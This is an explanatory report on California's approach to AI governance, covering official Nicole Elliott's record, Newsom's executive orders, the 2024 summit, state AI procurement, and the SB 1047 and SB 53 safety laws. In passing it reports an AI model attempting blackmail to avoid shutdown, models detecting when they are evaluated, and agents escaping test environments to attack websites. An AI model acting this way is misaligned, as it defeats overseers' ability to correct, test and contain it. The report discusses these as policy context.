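# Nicole Elliott and California's approach to AI governance: what the public record shows

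## Who is Nicole Elliott, and has she spoken publicly about AI?

Nicole Elliott is a California public official who ran the state's Department of Cannabis Control, which licenses and inspects cannabis businesses, from 2021 to 2025. She has made no known public statement on AI governance, meaning the laws, rules and official practices a government uses to steer how people build and use AI. The closest is a department letter she signed in July 2025, which describes a software tool for checking cannabis packaging. A later version of what appears to be the same tool uses AI, but the letter doesn't mention AI.

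Other California officials have discussed AI in public, and the state has a written policy on its own use of the technology. On 6 September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order (the 2023 order) on how the state should study, buy and use generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. The order led to the Joint California Summit on Generative AI in San Francisco on 29 May 2024 (the May 2024 summit). Jason Elliott, then Newsom's deputy chief of staff, was a featured speaker. He and Nicole Elliott are different people, so his remarks there are not evidence of her views.

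### Career

Two appointment notices from the governor's office, issued almost five years apart, describe most of her public career. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 7.13.21* (2021), she had been Newsom's senior advisor on cannabis since 2019 when he appointed her director of the new department. Before that, she was project manager at San Francisco's Office of Cannabis in 2017 and then its director until 2019. She had also worked for Newsom in 2009 and 2010, when he was mayor of San Francisco, on budget policy, scheduling and relations with the city's board. From 2011 to 2017 she held several posts under his successor, Edwin Lee, including director of legislative and government affairs.

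On 31 October 2025, she announced that she would leave the cannabis department at the end of the year. The passages of her LinkedIn post in MJBizDaily's *California cannabis czar announces departure* (2025) are about public trust, the department's staff and the difficulty of regulating a young industry. Newsom then named her to the California Water Commission, a post that requires Senate confirmation and pays $100 a day, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.22.26* (2026).

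Neither notice mentions any work on AI. The one institutional overlap is the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz), which helped host the May 2024 summit. Elliott had an advisory job there, according to the 2021 notice, but she had left by July 2021, more than two years before Newsom signed the 2023 order.

### The May 2024 summit

Nicole Elliott is not among the 31 featured speakers and panelists listed in Stanford HAI's *Joint California Summit on Generative AI*. The list does include Jason Elliott, Deputy Chief of Staff in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom. Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, was one of the summit's four hosts.

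Elliott's absence fits the pattern of the list. Apart from the chancellor of the community colleges, the state officials on it came from the governor's office or from bodies that Newsom's 2023 order had assigned specific tasks: the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology, the Department of Human Resources, the Labor and Workforce Development Agency, and GO-Biz. The Department of Cannabis Control had no such task, so its director would have been an odd choice for a panel.

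Still, the list shows only who had a featured place on the program. According to Stanford HAI's *Governor Newsom Convenes GenAI Leaders for Landmark Summit* (2024), more than 100 people gathered at the Commonwealth Club that day, so most of them may not have been on the program. She could have sat in the audience or asked a question from it. Accounts of the event can also omit featured participants. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024) names six panel speakers but not Jason Elliott, who is on the longer list. And a record of one event can't rule out remarks she may have made elsewhere.

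### Press releases and the reply to the State Auditor

Press releases are a natural place to look for anything Elliott said about AI as director, but the 2025 releases from her department that quote her are about cannabis. In March, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) quoted her on enforcement against unlicensed sellers, and the California Department of Cannabis Control quoted her on simplifying the rules for growers. In May, the California Department of Cannabis Control (2025) carried her comments on the legal industry. These few releases, from a term of more than four years, give a fair idea of what she usually spoke about but cannot settle whether she ever mentioned AI.

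Cal Poly Humboldt's *Nicole Elliot, Director of the California Department of Cannabis Control* is an interview with her about her work. Its summary covers her start in politics, her sociology degree, cannabis regulation and environmental stewardship, but does not mention AI.

In August 2025, the State Auditor published a review of how California's cannabis department polices packaging that might attract children. The California State Auditor (2025) included the department's full response, a six-page letter dated 22 July 2025 and signed by Nicole Elliott. The auditor had suggested that the state review packaging before products go on sale, and the department objected to the workload. Maryland, which has such a system, receives about 200 label submissions a month from 23 licensees. California has 1,921 licensees who may label cannabis goods, so at the same rate the department would expect more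 than 16,700 submissions a month.

As part of its alternative, the department said it was "developing and testing an innovative tool", software to help apply packaging standards uniformly that a business could use while still designing a package. The department hoped the tool would make evaluating package images more efficient without great expense. Initial testing had begun, and the California Department of Technology would review the tool before deployment. The letter later calls it a "planned IT tool".

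The letter does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "GenAI", though a reader in July 2025 could have guessed that a program for judging whether a picture appeals to children would use AI. The letter contains no view on the technology, its risks, or how the state should govern it. The promised review by the Department of Technology comes closest, since it is a check on software before the state uses it, but the department did not present it as an AI safeguard.

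### The packaging tool

The tool is now called the Cannabis Product Image Analyzer. The department had to report its progress to the auditor at intervals, and California State Auditor's *Department of Cannabis Control* collects those reports. In the first, from autumn 2025, the department mentioned "a technological tool to support staff". In the second, from early 2026, it said it had completed an internal version in November 2025, when Nicole Elliott was still director. That version flags images that may appeal to young people. Staff check every result, and people make the final decision. The third report, from a year after the audit, describes a version adapted for businesses.

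The department did not use the term AI in any of these replies. At a legislative hearing in February 2026, after Elliott had left, the department's deputy director of government affairs, Christina Dempsey, spoke of "enhanced technology tools" for evaluating product images, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Joint Legislative Audit* (2026).

The public version of the tool opened on 8 June 2026, as Lange reported in *California Cannabis Regulators Launch AI Packaging Compliance Tool*. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *About CPIA* explains that users upload pictures of a package, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reviews them against the regulations that staff apply, with the older GPT-4.1 as a backup, and users receive a compliance report for each image. The disclaimer in the department's *Cannabis Product Image Analyzer* warns that the evaluation of the same image may change from day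 to day, and that the department can still find a violation after a favorable result. When Lange's publication ran two packages from the audit through the tool, the tool marked both as potentially noncompliant, although department staff had earlier cleared them.

Because the public tool grew out of the internal one, the internal one probably used AI too. If so, the department adopted an AI system under Nicole Elliott, but it is not known who chose the technology or what she thought of it. The public tool launched about five months after she left, so its launch is not evidence of her views. Lange quotes her in the article on the launch, but the quotation comes from the July 2025 letter and is about how hard it is to define what attracts children, not about the AI tool.

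The California State Auditor's *Department of Cannabis Control* (2025) also describes a second tool, which is easy to mistake for the first. In December 2024, the department drew up a scoring sheet on which staff would rate a package from 0 to 3 on each of seven criteria and add up the points. Nothing in the description of the sheet involves AI.

### The 2023 order

The state's general policy on GenAI applied to her department as it did to every other. The policy is set out in the State of California's *Executive order* (2023), which contains seven numbered instructions, most with deadlines between early November 2023 and January 2025.

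| Deadline | What Newsom required |
|---|---|
| Within 60 days | A report on the most beneficial uses of GenAI in state government and on its risks; an inventory of every department's current high-risk uses |
| January 2024 | General guidelines on procurement (the process and rules by which government buys goods and services), on use, and on training |
| March 2024 | An analysis of the threats that GenAI poses to critical energy infrastructure; secure environments, or "sandboxes", for testing GenAI projects |
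| July 2024 | Guidelines for judging the effects of GenAI tools on vulnerable communities; consideration of pilot projects by all agencies; training for state workers |
| January 2025 | Revised terms for project approval, procurement and contracts; criteria for judging GenAI's impact on the state workforce |

Newsom's example of a "high-risk" use is a GenAI system that makes a consequential decision about someone's access to essential goods and services. The first report had to focus on such cases, and also cover malicious users, unintended effects, and risks to democratic and legal processes, public health and the economy.

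The energy study covered catastrophic risk in more depth than the rest of the order. Newsom asked two state security centers to consider attacks or failures that could cause mass casualties or environmental emergencies, and to brief him in a classified session. Any recommendations they could make public had to address how to test and monitor systems regularly and how to keep them "under effective human control".

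Newsom told four agencies to build their purchasing guidelines on two federal documents: the AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from the White House. The guidelines had to address safety, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, and notifying people when material is produced by GenAI. The pilots were to measure whether GenAI improves Californians' access to government services and helps state employees do their jobs. Training for those employees had to cover how to recognize inaccurate output, fabricated text, and bias. The order repeatedly requires agencies to consult the workforce or the organizations that represent it.

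All of these duties fall on the state, so the order would affect private AI developers mainly through the terms on which California buys their products. Agencies had to "consider" pilot projects but did not have to run any. Newsom also included the usual clause that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. His public explanation was similarly cautious. "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside," he said in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*.

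The text does not mention cannabis, but its general obligations applied to Nicole Elliott's agency because it was a department under the governor's authority. The agency had to appoint a senior manager to report its high-risk uses of GenAI, and it had to consider pilots. Its lawyers had to evaluate periodically whether GenAI affected the matters it regulates and recommend updates where appropriate. These duties would have produced internal paperwork on AI during her term, but none required a public statement from a director.

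California's Government Operations Agency took the lead in carrying out the order. The agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* includes a workforce report from July 2024 and a guide for state bodies from February 2025. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued a newer order directing state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

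The summit came from the sixth instruction, in which Newsom directed GO-Biz, in consultation with the Government Operations Agency, to pursue a formal partnership with Stanford HAI and the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. The partners would study how GenAI affects California and what the state should do to advance its lead in the industry. Starting in fall 2023, they would also plan a joint summit for 2024. Newsom directed that the summit cover GenAI's impact on California and its workforce, and how everyone involved could "support growth in a manner that safeguards Californians".

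## What did Jason Elliott and the May 2024 summit's speakers say about innovation and safety?

Jason Elliott's few public remarks on AI are mostly about how politicians should make decisions on it, not how dangerous it is. Speaking for Newsom in 2023, he stressed California's lead in the industry. Since leaving office in 2024, he has argued that lawmakers should rely on evidence and revise their positions often. What he said at the May 2024 summit is unknown.

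Press accounts of the summit focus on a conversation between Newsom and two academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Both academics wanted AI to develop under public leadership, and Li said the idea that it might wipe out humanity was science fiction. A year later, a report that Li and Chayes helped lead found growing evidence for concerns about losing control of AI.

### Jason Elliott in the governor's office

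Jason Elliott has spent most of his career working for Newsom or close to him. According to Stanford HAI's *Jason Elliott*, he worked in the San Francisco mayor's office for nearly a decade, starting under Newsom and rising to chief of staff under Edwin Lee and then London Breed. He advised Newsom's campaign for governor and became his deputy chief of staff. He led the administration's work on housing and homelessness for several years, so AI was only one part of his portfolio.

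Jason Elliott's earliest known comment on AI dates from November 2023, less than three months after Newsom signed the 2023 order. He told a reporter for Bloomberg Law's *California Will Temper AI Policy by Studying Industry Impact* (2023) that Newsom intended to defend the state's leadership in AI and would consider economic harm when deciding on AI bills, case by case. The reporter paraphrased these remarks, and only the article's opening is free to read. The remarks are good evidence of the priorities the governor's office wanted to publicize, but weaker evidence of Elliott's own opinion. They also don't show how much economic harm Newsom would accept for the sake of safety.

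Jason Elliott gave his next interview as he prepared to leave the administration. The page for KQED's *Newsom's "Swiss Army Knife" Advisor Reflects Upon Leaving the Administration* (2024) lists AI regulation among the issues he had handled. It has a photograph of him taken the day before the summit, but no transcript.

### Jason Elliott after he left office

In July 2024, he founded Versus Solutions, a consulting firm that works for companies and on political campaigns. He also holds a fellowship in California policy at Stanford HAI. Since founding the firm, he has spoken for himself, but he is not a detached observer, because his role advising Newsom "has never stopped", according to Capitol Weekly (2026).

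In July 2025, Jason Elliott joined a panel on AI legislation at a conference in Sacramento. The moderator asked about a new report on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Newsom had requested it from Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Jason Elliott said the report was meant not to "demonize or validate or sideline" but to give the legislature an "evidence-based anchor", according to Capitol Weekly's *California and AI* (2025).

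According to the same article, he worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report lists him among the reviewers of the March 2025 draft, not among the writers.

On the panel he also discussed a 2024 bill that extended the ban on child sexual abuse material to computer-generated images. He wanted lawmakers to treat other crimes involving AI, such as scams against the elderly, in a similar way. "If it's illegal before AI, it's illegal with AI," he said. This principle works well when a person uses AI to commit a familiar crime, but it is less helpful for dealing with accidents or deciding what tests a developer should run before releasing a model, because there may be no older offense to extend.

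His most recent known comments appeared in a May 2026 NBC News story about whether Newsom was becoming tougher on AI companies ahead of a possible run for president. The story survives in a reformatted copy, NBC News Clone's *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI*. *Gavin Newsom* (2026), a blog post dated 27 May, credits the same opening to NBC.

Jason Elliott defended Newsom by saying that taking a problem seriously does not make every proposed solution a proper one. He added that every elected official's position should evolve "from week to week and month to month" because the technology changes so fast. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps distinguish changing position because of new evidence from doing so because of polls. In a poll cited in the story, 71% of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, so Newsom had both kinds of reason to change.

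### How the summit worked

GO-Biz and the Government Operations Agency organized the summit with the two university partners named in the 2023 order. The summit was meant to cover the subjects Newsom had set in that order and to explore how the state could best use GenAI to serve Californians. The program ran from nine to five, with a public livestream.

Stanford HAI thanked Kathy Kwan, Alan Eustace and the McGovern Foundation for the summit's seed funding, and five other organizations for in-kind support. Senior staff from three of those five, the Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and the San Francisco Foundation, were among the featured speakers.

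Panelists discussed the future of work, the use of AI against urgent problems such as climate change, and the infrastructure barriers to such uses, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom. The sources reviewed do not show which session Jason Elliott joined. The speakers list does not match people to panels, and the two press accounts of Newsom's conversation do not mention Elliott. The governor's office said a recording was available, but the Stanford HAI page for the livestream gives only its start time.

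### Newsom's conversation with Li and Chayes

Newsom led the conversation, which lasted about an hour. "How the hell do we stay on top of this?" he asked, according to GovTech's *AI Summit*.

Li said that extinction scenarios were overplayed "sci-fi" and that bias, loss of privacy, shifts in the labor market, and democratic unrest fed by misinformation were "much more real problems". She may have meant that these problems were already happening, that they were more likely, or that the evidence for them was better.

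The last of these readings can be checked against the 2025 report that she co-led. Bommasani and colleagues sort risks by strength of evidence, following an international assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bias and privacy violations are among the risks with clear evidence of harm. Another group, for which the evidence is unclear but growing, includes large-scale effects on the labor market, AI-assisted biological attacks, and loss of control, in which a model acts harmfully without a human directly controlling it.

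By that standard, the evidence for one of the threats Li called real was no better than the evidence for loss of control. But loss of control doesn't have to lead to extinction, and the report had many contributors, so it doesn't show that Li changed her mind.

Chayes was more concerned with access. She wanted government to use open and transparent GenAI models, separate from those companies develop, and combine them with state data in areas such as health care and social services. Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* reports that she also opposed building AI on a proprietary framework and wanted it to be open source so anyone could have it for free.

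She also thought openness would make AI safer. If many communities use AI, and not just a few large companies, she argued, more people test it and find where it goes wrong. She said the solution to many of the risks was to release the technology and keep "testing the heck out of it", always with a human in the loop.

This is a good way to find faults that users can notice, such as a benefits chatbot that gives wrong answers. It is less effective against people who want to cause harm. A fraudster can download an open model as easily as a health clinic can, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

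Newsom asked whether 2024 might bring the last free and fair election, and Chayes said it was "possible". Li agreed that the threat to democracy was real. She thought public education was essential to countering the threat, and that society had done a poor job of that education on social media.

Neither press account explains how Chayes thought elections might end or how likely she thought it was. If the danger was misinformation, the open models she argued for have a drawback, because they also give propagandists better tools. Her answer also shows that she took seriously a harm that had not yet happened and might be permanent, so doubts about extinction need a better reason than the lack of a precedent.

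Newsom worried about lawmakers. He said about 20 AI bills were moving through the legislature, written by people with varying levels of understanding. "We don't want to screw this up," he said, "but we don't want it to screw us up." He also wanted California to keep its lead, saying, "I don't want to cede this space to other states or other countries."

Li criticized a bill that would regulate models by size, measured in computing power. She feared it would hurt smaller developers and protect big companies. In the Courthouse News account, she did not dispute that large models might need rules. Her 2025 report called such thresholds often imperfect but necessary.

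### Can innovation and safety advance together?

In the summit's official announcement, Chayes called for an approach that "incentivizes innovation while ensuring safety". Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, went further when Newsom named him an AI adviser in September 2026, saying, "Innovation and safety go hand in hand in any responsible marketplace" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

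Reich's reason was that people will get the benefits of AI only if sound oversight leads them to trust it. Bommasani and colleagues cite seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as cases in which regulation supported both innovation and public trust. Chayes's argument about testing in use also supports the same conclusion, since a widely used product gives its makers more chances to find and fix mistakes.

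Both arguments work best when failures are visible and small enough to learn from, which is true of much of what Li worried about, including bias and breaches of privacy. But a safety test can also delay a product or raise its cost, and the company that runs it may fall behind one that doesn't. In his 2023 comment, Jason Elliott assumed that safety rules could slow the industry, since otherwise Newsom would have had no economic harm to weigh when he decided on bills.

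The arguments are weakest for rare, irreversible disasters. The 2025 report warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms", while noting that experts disagree on how likely this is. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from the international assessment. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may make rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to act.

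Testing doesn't fully resolve the dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests could understate the harm a model would do in real use. They considered these effects benign at the time, but a possible sign of future trouble. They also argue that policymakers need not wait for a disaster to act, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm.

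State Senator Scott Wiener argued for taking catastrophic risk seriously at the 2025 conference where Jason Elliott also spoke. Wiener represents San Francisco and wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before. In Capitol Weekly's transcript, *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025), he praises AI's contribution to medicine and farming, then cites what AI companies had reported about their own models. OpenAI had rated its latest model a "medium risk" for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had reported that a model tried to blackmail a developer to prevent a shutdown.

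Wiener wanted California to lead in "innovation around AI safety", and did not say that innovation and safety conflict. He objected to leaving safety to the developers. He said all the large labs had publicly promised to evaluate their models, but when he put that promise into a bill, "there was a lot of opposition". A company might dislike a bill's legal details and still run the tests, so the opposition doesn't prove that the promises were empty. His point about timing is harder to answer. He said that with social media, governments acted only when it was "pretty much too late".

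Later in the same session, Wiener complained about environmental reviews that block new buildings. He said California legislates "for the worst case scenario" and so makes it impossible to do anything good. Opponents of AI regulation could say the same about his bills. He did not address the parallel, but a plausible reply is that a badly placed factory does local damage and cities can still control it through permits, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

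Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. In March 2026 he told Axios (2026) that he was not a "doomer" but believed in guardrails. In September, amid alarm over incidents of AI systems going rogue, he revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang reported. His new advisers have before them proposals that include placing independent reviewers inside frontier AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for their models.

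Another of those advisers, the former White House official Jason Goldman, said that one of the hardest questions was "whether a model can be reliably shut down". Chayes's method of testing in public use is a poor way to find out, because a model that failed would already be running with no reliable way to stop it.

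## How did state officials describe California as a buyer and regulator of AI, and what did they say about workers?

State officials presented California as a careful buyer that tries AI tools cheaply before paying for them, and as a regulator that can make AI safer without driving the industry away. Newsom's record as a regulator is less consistent. He vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, signed a milder law in 2025, and in September 2026 asked for proposals, not yet law, that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed.

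Officials said AI would assist state employees, not replace them. In 2024 Newsom promised to include labor in discussions about AI at work, and in May 2026 he told agencies to study how to respond if AI eliminates jobs. He left costly questions open, including whether displaced workers should get severance pay.

### What a department must do before it buys GenAI

The Government Operations Agency published interim purchasing guidelines on 21 March 2024, to carry out part of the 2023 order. Shapanka (2024), a lawyer who advises technology companies, explains that the rules are stricter when a department sets out to buy GenAI (an "intentional" purchase) than when GenAI comes inside some other product (an "incidental" one), such as a writing assistant in an office program. His summary and The Press Democrat's *If California government wants to use AI* together give these steps for an intentional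 purchase:

1. The department explains why it needs GenAI.
2. It names an employee to monitor the tool continuously.
3. It assesses the risks to individuals and society, including whether the tool makes the agency more likely to harm the public.
4. It sends the contract to the Department of Technology for review before signing.
5. It trains executives, technical experts and other staff, including on how to prevent discrimination.
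6. It tests the tool before putting it to use, and sets up a team to keep monitoring it.

For an incidental purchase, the department can skip the written explanation, the testing and the dedicated team. The contract review is probably the strongest check, because it involves people other than those who want the tool. The same department was due to review the cannabis packaging tool, though in her letter Nicole Elliott did not cite these guidelines as the reason.

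The guidelines cover only generative AI, so they leave out other software that has hurt Californians. The Press Democrat cites a 2022 finding by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office that California denied more than 600,000 unemployment claims after it began using an identity-checking service and a fraud-detection algorithm. The guidelines would not have applied to either tool because neither produces text or images.

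Amy Tong, then secretary of the Government Operations Agency, said this did not make the guidelines weak. She and the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, compared the state's work on GenAI to writing a book, in which the contract rules were "like an introduction or table of contents" and later documents would be the chapters. That is a fair defense of a first step, but algorithms that aren't generative can also wrongly cut off someone's benefits. A rule based on what a tool decides would have protected more people than one based on how the tool works.

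### From a $1 trial to a contract

Seven weeks after publishing the guidelines, the state announced trials with five companies, as Nguyễn reported in *California partners with 5 tech firms to use AI* (2024). State workers would test the tools internally for six months, and the companies would receive $1. Officials called all the tools low risk because none handled confidential or personal information. Tong called it "a very good sign" that companies were turning their attention to government services. She said "GenAI doesn't wait for you," but would not say when a successful tool might go into use.

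One of the trials was at the Department of Tax and Fee Administration, whose call center had taken more than 660,000 calls the previous year. Staff had to look up the relevant tax code by hand while listening to the caller. The proposed assistant would follow the call and bring up the code, and the worker would decide whether to use it.

Nick Maduros, who ran the department, said of the trial, "If it turns out it doesn't serve the public better, then we're out $1." The fee was $1, but the trial also took staff time.

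The ten-month trial led to a contract on 29 April 2025. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025), the contractor is Symsoft Solutions, and its assistant uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The assistant searches more than 16,000 pages of reference material to help staff answer questions by phone and live chat. Trista Gonzalez, by then the department's director, called the project a "proof point" for deciding whether to use the technology in other state call centers. Newsom announced two other contracts that day, both for road traffic and safety.

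The announcement says the assistant reduces the time an average inquiry takes, but gives no figures for the time saved or for accuracy. Both matter by Maduros's own standard of serving the public better, because a quick wrong answer about taxes can cost a caller money. Nguyễn mentions a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. California's design is safer because a trained worker can check the tool's answer before the caller hears it, but a worker with a long queue may stop checking.

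Meredith Lee, a technical adviser at UC Berkeley, praised the state's testing and its use of workers' feedback. She warned that testing for "some small amount of time" was not enough and that the state had to keep examining the tools after deployment.

Maduros had since taken Tong's old job, leading the agency that issued the purchasing guidelines. He said the contracts improved government service and showed governments elsewhere what California's AI industry could do for them. The state was promoting the industry as well as buying from it, which gave officials a reason to want the trials to succeed. If the state published the results, outsiders could judge whether the trials had succeeded.

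### How purchasing terms can influence companies

A large buyer can change what companies do without passing a law by refusing to buy from those that don't meet its terms. For example, California required companies in the 2024 trials to disclose which language models they had built their tools on. A company that improves a product to win a state contract may also find it cheaper to sell that version to everyone than to maintain two. Shapanka expected that state purchasing standards could add to the patchwork of AI rules companies face.

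This influence is limited because a company that doesn't want the state's business can ignore the terms. The terms may also have less effect on a company that supplies the state through a contractor. In the tax department's project, the state's contractor is Symsoft, so conditions in the contract would affect how Anthropic builds Claude only if Symsoft passed them on and Anthropic wanted the sale enough to comply.

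On 30 March 2026, Newsom tried to use purchasing more deliberately. He told the Government Operations Agency to plan a new way of vetting companies, based partly on how they "attest and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*).

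He also allowed the state to approve vendors independently of the federal government if necessary. He had accused the Trump administration of trying to make companies violate their users' privacy. The Department of Technology was to advise on watermarking AI-generated images and altered video.

The March order has little legal force. It directed an agency to write a plan and imposed no duty on AI companies that don't sell to the state. An executive order is also easier for a later governor to undo than a statute. Under "attest and explain," even companies that do sell to the state are asked to describe their own safeguards. A false statement in a contract can have legal consequences, but only if somebody discovers it.

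### The veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53

SB 1047 would have applied whether or not a company sold anything to the state. It would have required developers of large AI models to test them for safety before release and held developers accountable for potential harm, according to The Hill. It also included a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said the bill did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", whether it made critical decisions or whether it used sensitive data (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). He also said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

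This objection is strong for harms that depend on where people use a model, but weaker for harms that depend on what the model can do. A program that sorts benefit claims needs more scrutiny than one that drafts birthday messages, even if both run on the same model. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its owner released it to draft birthday messages. The incidents that later alarmed Newsom began in testing environments, before anyone had deployed the systems for a high-risk purpose.

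Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied the following summer that it had put into law tests that developers had already promised to run. Newsom's objection doesn't really address this point, because he could have asked for a narrower bill that still required the promised tests.

Instead, Newsom asked Li, Chayes and Cuéllar to study the question, and their report informed the next bill, SB 53, also by Wiener. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to a California State Assembly committee's summary, the law requires a large developer of frontier models to write a safety framework describing how it handles specified high-risk situations, publish the framework on its website and comply with it.

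Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations, according to the Governor of California (2025).

SB 53 made a voluntary promise enforceable, which partly met Wiener's complaint. But each developer still writes its own framework, so one company could publish a demanding framework and another a lax one, and each would break the law only by departing from what it wrote. The California Legislature also exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the frameworks work.

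*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, and The Hill quotes the company's policy head, Jack Clark, praising its "meaningful transparency requirements". A regulated company's support could mean that the law is well designed or that it requires little the company wasn't already doing.

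### Do these decisions fit the economic test of 2023?

In 2023 Jason Elliott said Newsom would consider economic harm when deciding on AI bills. Newsom's decision on SB 53 fits that description best. When he signed the bill, he said California could protect communities "while also ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive", according to VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025).

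Newsom said he vetoed the bill because of which systems it covered, and he did not estimate what it would cost. But strict rules for harmless uses would add expense with little benefit, so economic harm may have been part of his objection.

By September 2026, the Governor of California had stopped describing a trade-off between regulation and economic growth. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he wrote that California's laws proved innovation and growth to be "fully compatible" with sensible regulation, which, if true of every rule, would leave no economic harm to consider.

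His evidence was that 32 of the top 50 private AI companies were based in California. In September 2024, before SB 53, the governor's office had also counted 32 of the world's 50 leading GenAI companies in the state, so the law has not caused an obvious exodus. But SB 53 took effect only in 2026 and requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so the count is of little use in predicting how companies would respond to tougher rules.

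The 2023 test is also vague enough to support almost any decision. The governor's office never said how much economic harm would be too much, or how much danger would justify that harm. Newsom could use the same test to reject a kill switch in 2024 and to ask for one in 2026 if he thought the danger had grown.

### What Newsom asked for in September 2026

There was some reason to think so. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' websites, as Kuang reported. On 18 September 2026, Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency two months to recommend changes to state law. He asked about four measures:

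- independent evaluators working inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- independent checks of the safety documents that developers must file
- a kill switch, with regular checks that it works
- a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report, to include loss of control

He asked for advice on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of these measures but did not impose them. The agency's report, released on 18 November, goes further than his request in some respects. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

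| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Developer must test before release | Developer publishes and follows its own framework | Independent testing against state standards |
| Shutdown | Developer must have a kill switch | No requirement | Developer must show it can shut a model down, and the state can order it to |

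According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use its shutdown power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of the current 15 days.

The state would also license the auditors and might assign them to companies, which addresses a concern that Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR had raised with state senators. He said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

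The most disputed recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The agency recommended giving the state the power to cap it, but did not recommend using that power immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, calls for a cap now because by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But an immediate cap could stop useful research that would never have caused a disaster. Whether it is safe to wait depends largely on whether officials would see the danger coming. The report's proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research would help officials do so.

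Maduros said of the plan that safety and innovation were "two sides of the same coin", so the state did not have to choose between them. A power to cap a line of research is a poor example of this, because the state would use it when it thought some innovation was too dangerous to continue.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably make the decisions. In September, neither Becerra nor his opponent would commit to Newsom's proposals, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning, Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes him as saying that trust must come from verification, "not pinky promises".

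### What officials and unions said about workers

In May 2024, Maduros said the tax department's assistant was there to help state workers, not replace them, according to Nguyễn. What labor leaders and state officials said about jobs at the summit later that month is unknown.

The 2025 contract is consistent with what he said, but doesn't guarantee it. At peak tax times the department had been moving 280 employees from other work to help in the call center. It expected the assistant to reduce the need for this, so those employees would stay at their usual jobs. But if each call takes less time, the department could eventually use the time saved to shorten waits or to leave jobs unfilled.

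In the contract announcement, Susan Rodriguez, the chief negotiator for SEIU Local 1000, a state employees' union, said technology should "lift workers up, not push them out" and asked that workers have a real voice in how the state develops and uses these tools.

Newsom had already made a similar promise when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His office said it would "immediately" work with academics to convene labor and private companies on using GenAI in the workplace, and committed to continuing its partnerships with public-sector unions on procurement. The announcement included no meeting date or required outcome for the discussions. It also presented employers' adoption of GenAI as a given, leaving labor to discuss how they would adopt it.

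His order of 21 May 2026 starts from a darker possibility, that AI will put many people out of work. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), agencies must:

- report on early signs of job disruption, in consultation with labor, industry and academic experts
- build a dashboard showing AI's impact across sectors
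- recommend changes within 180 days to the state law that makes employers give notice of mass layoffs
- review severance and other compensation, including company stock
- look for ways to expand worker ownership and job training

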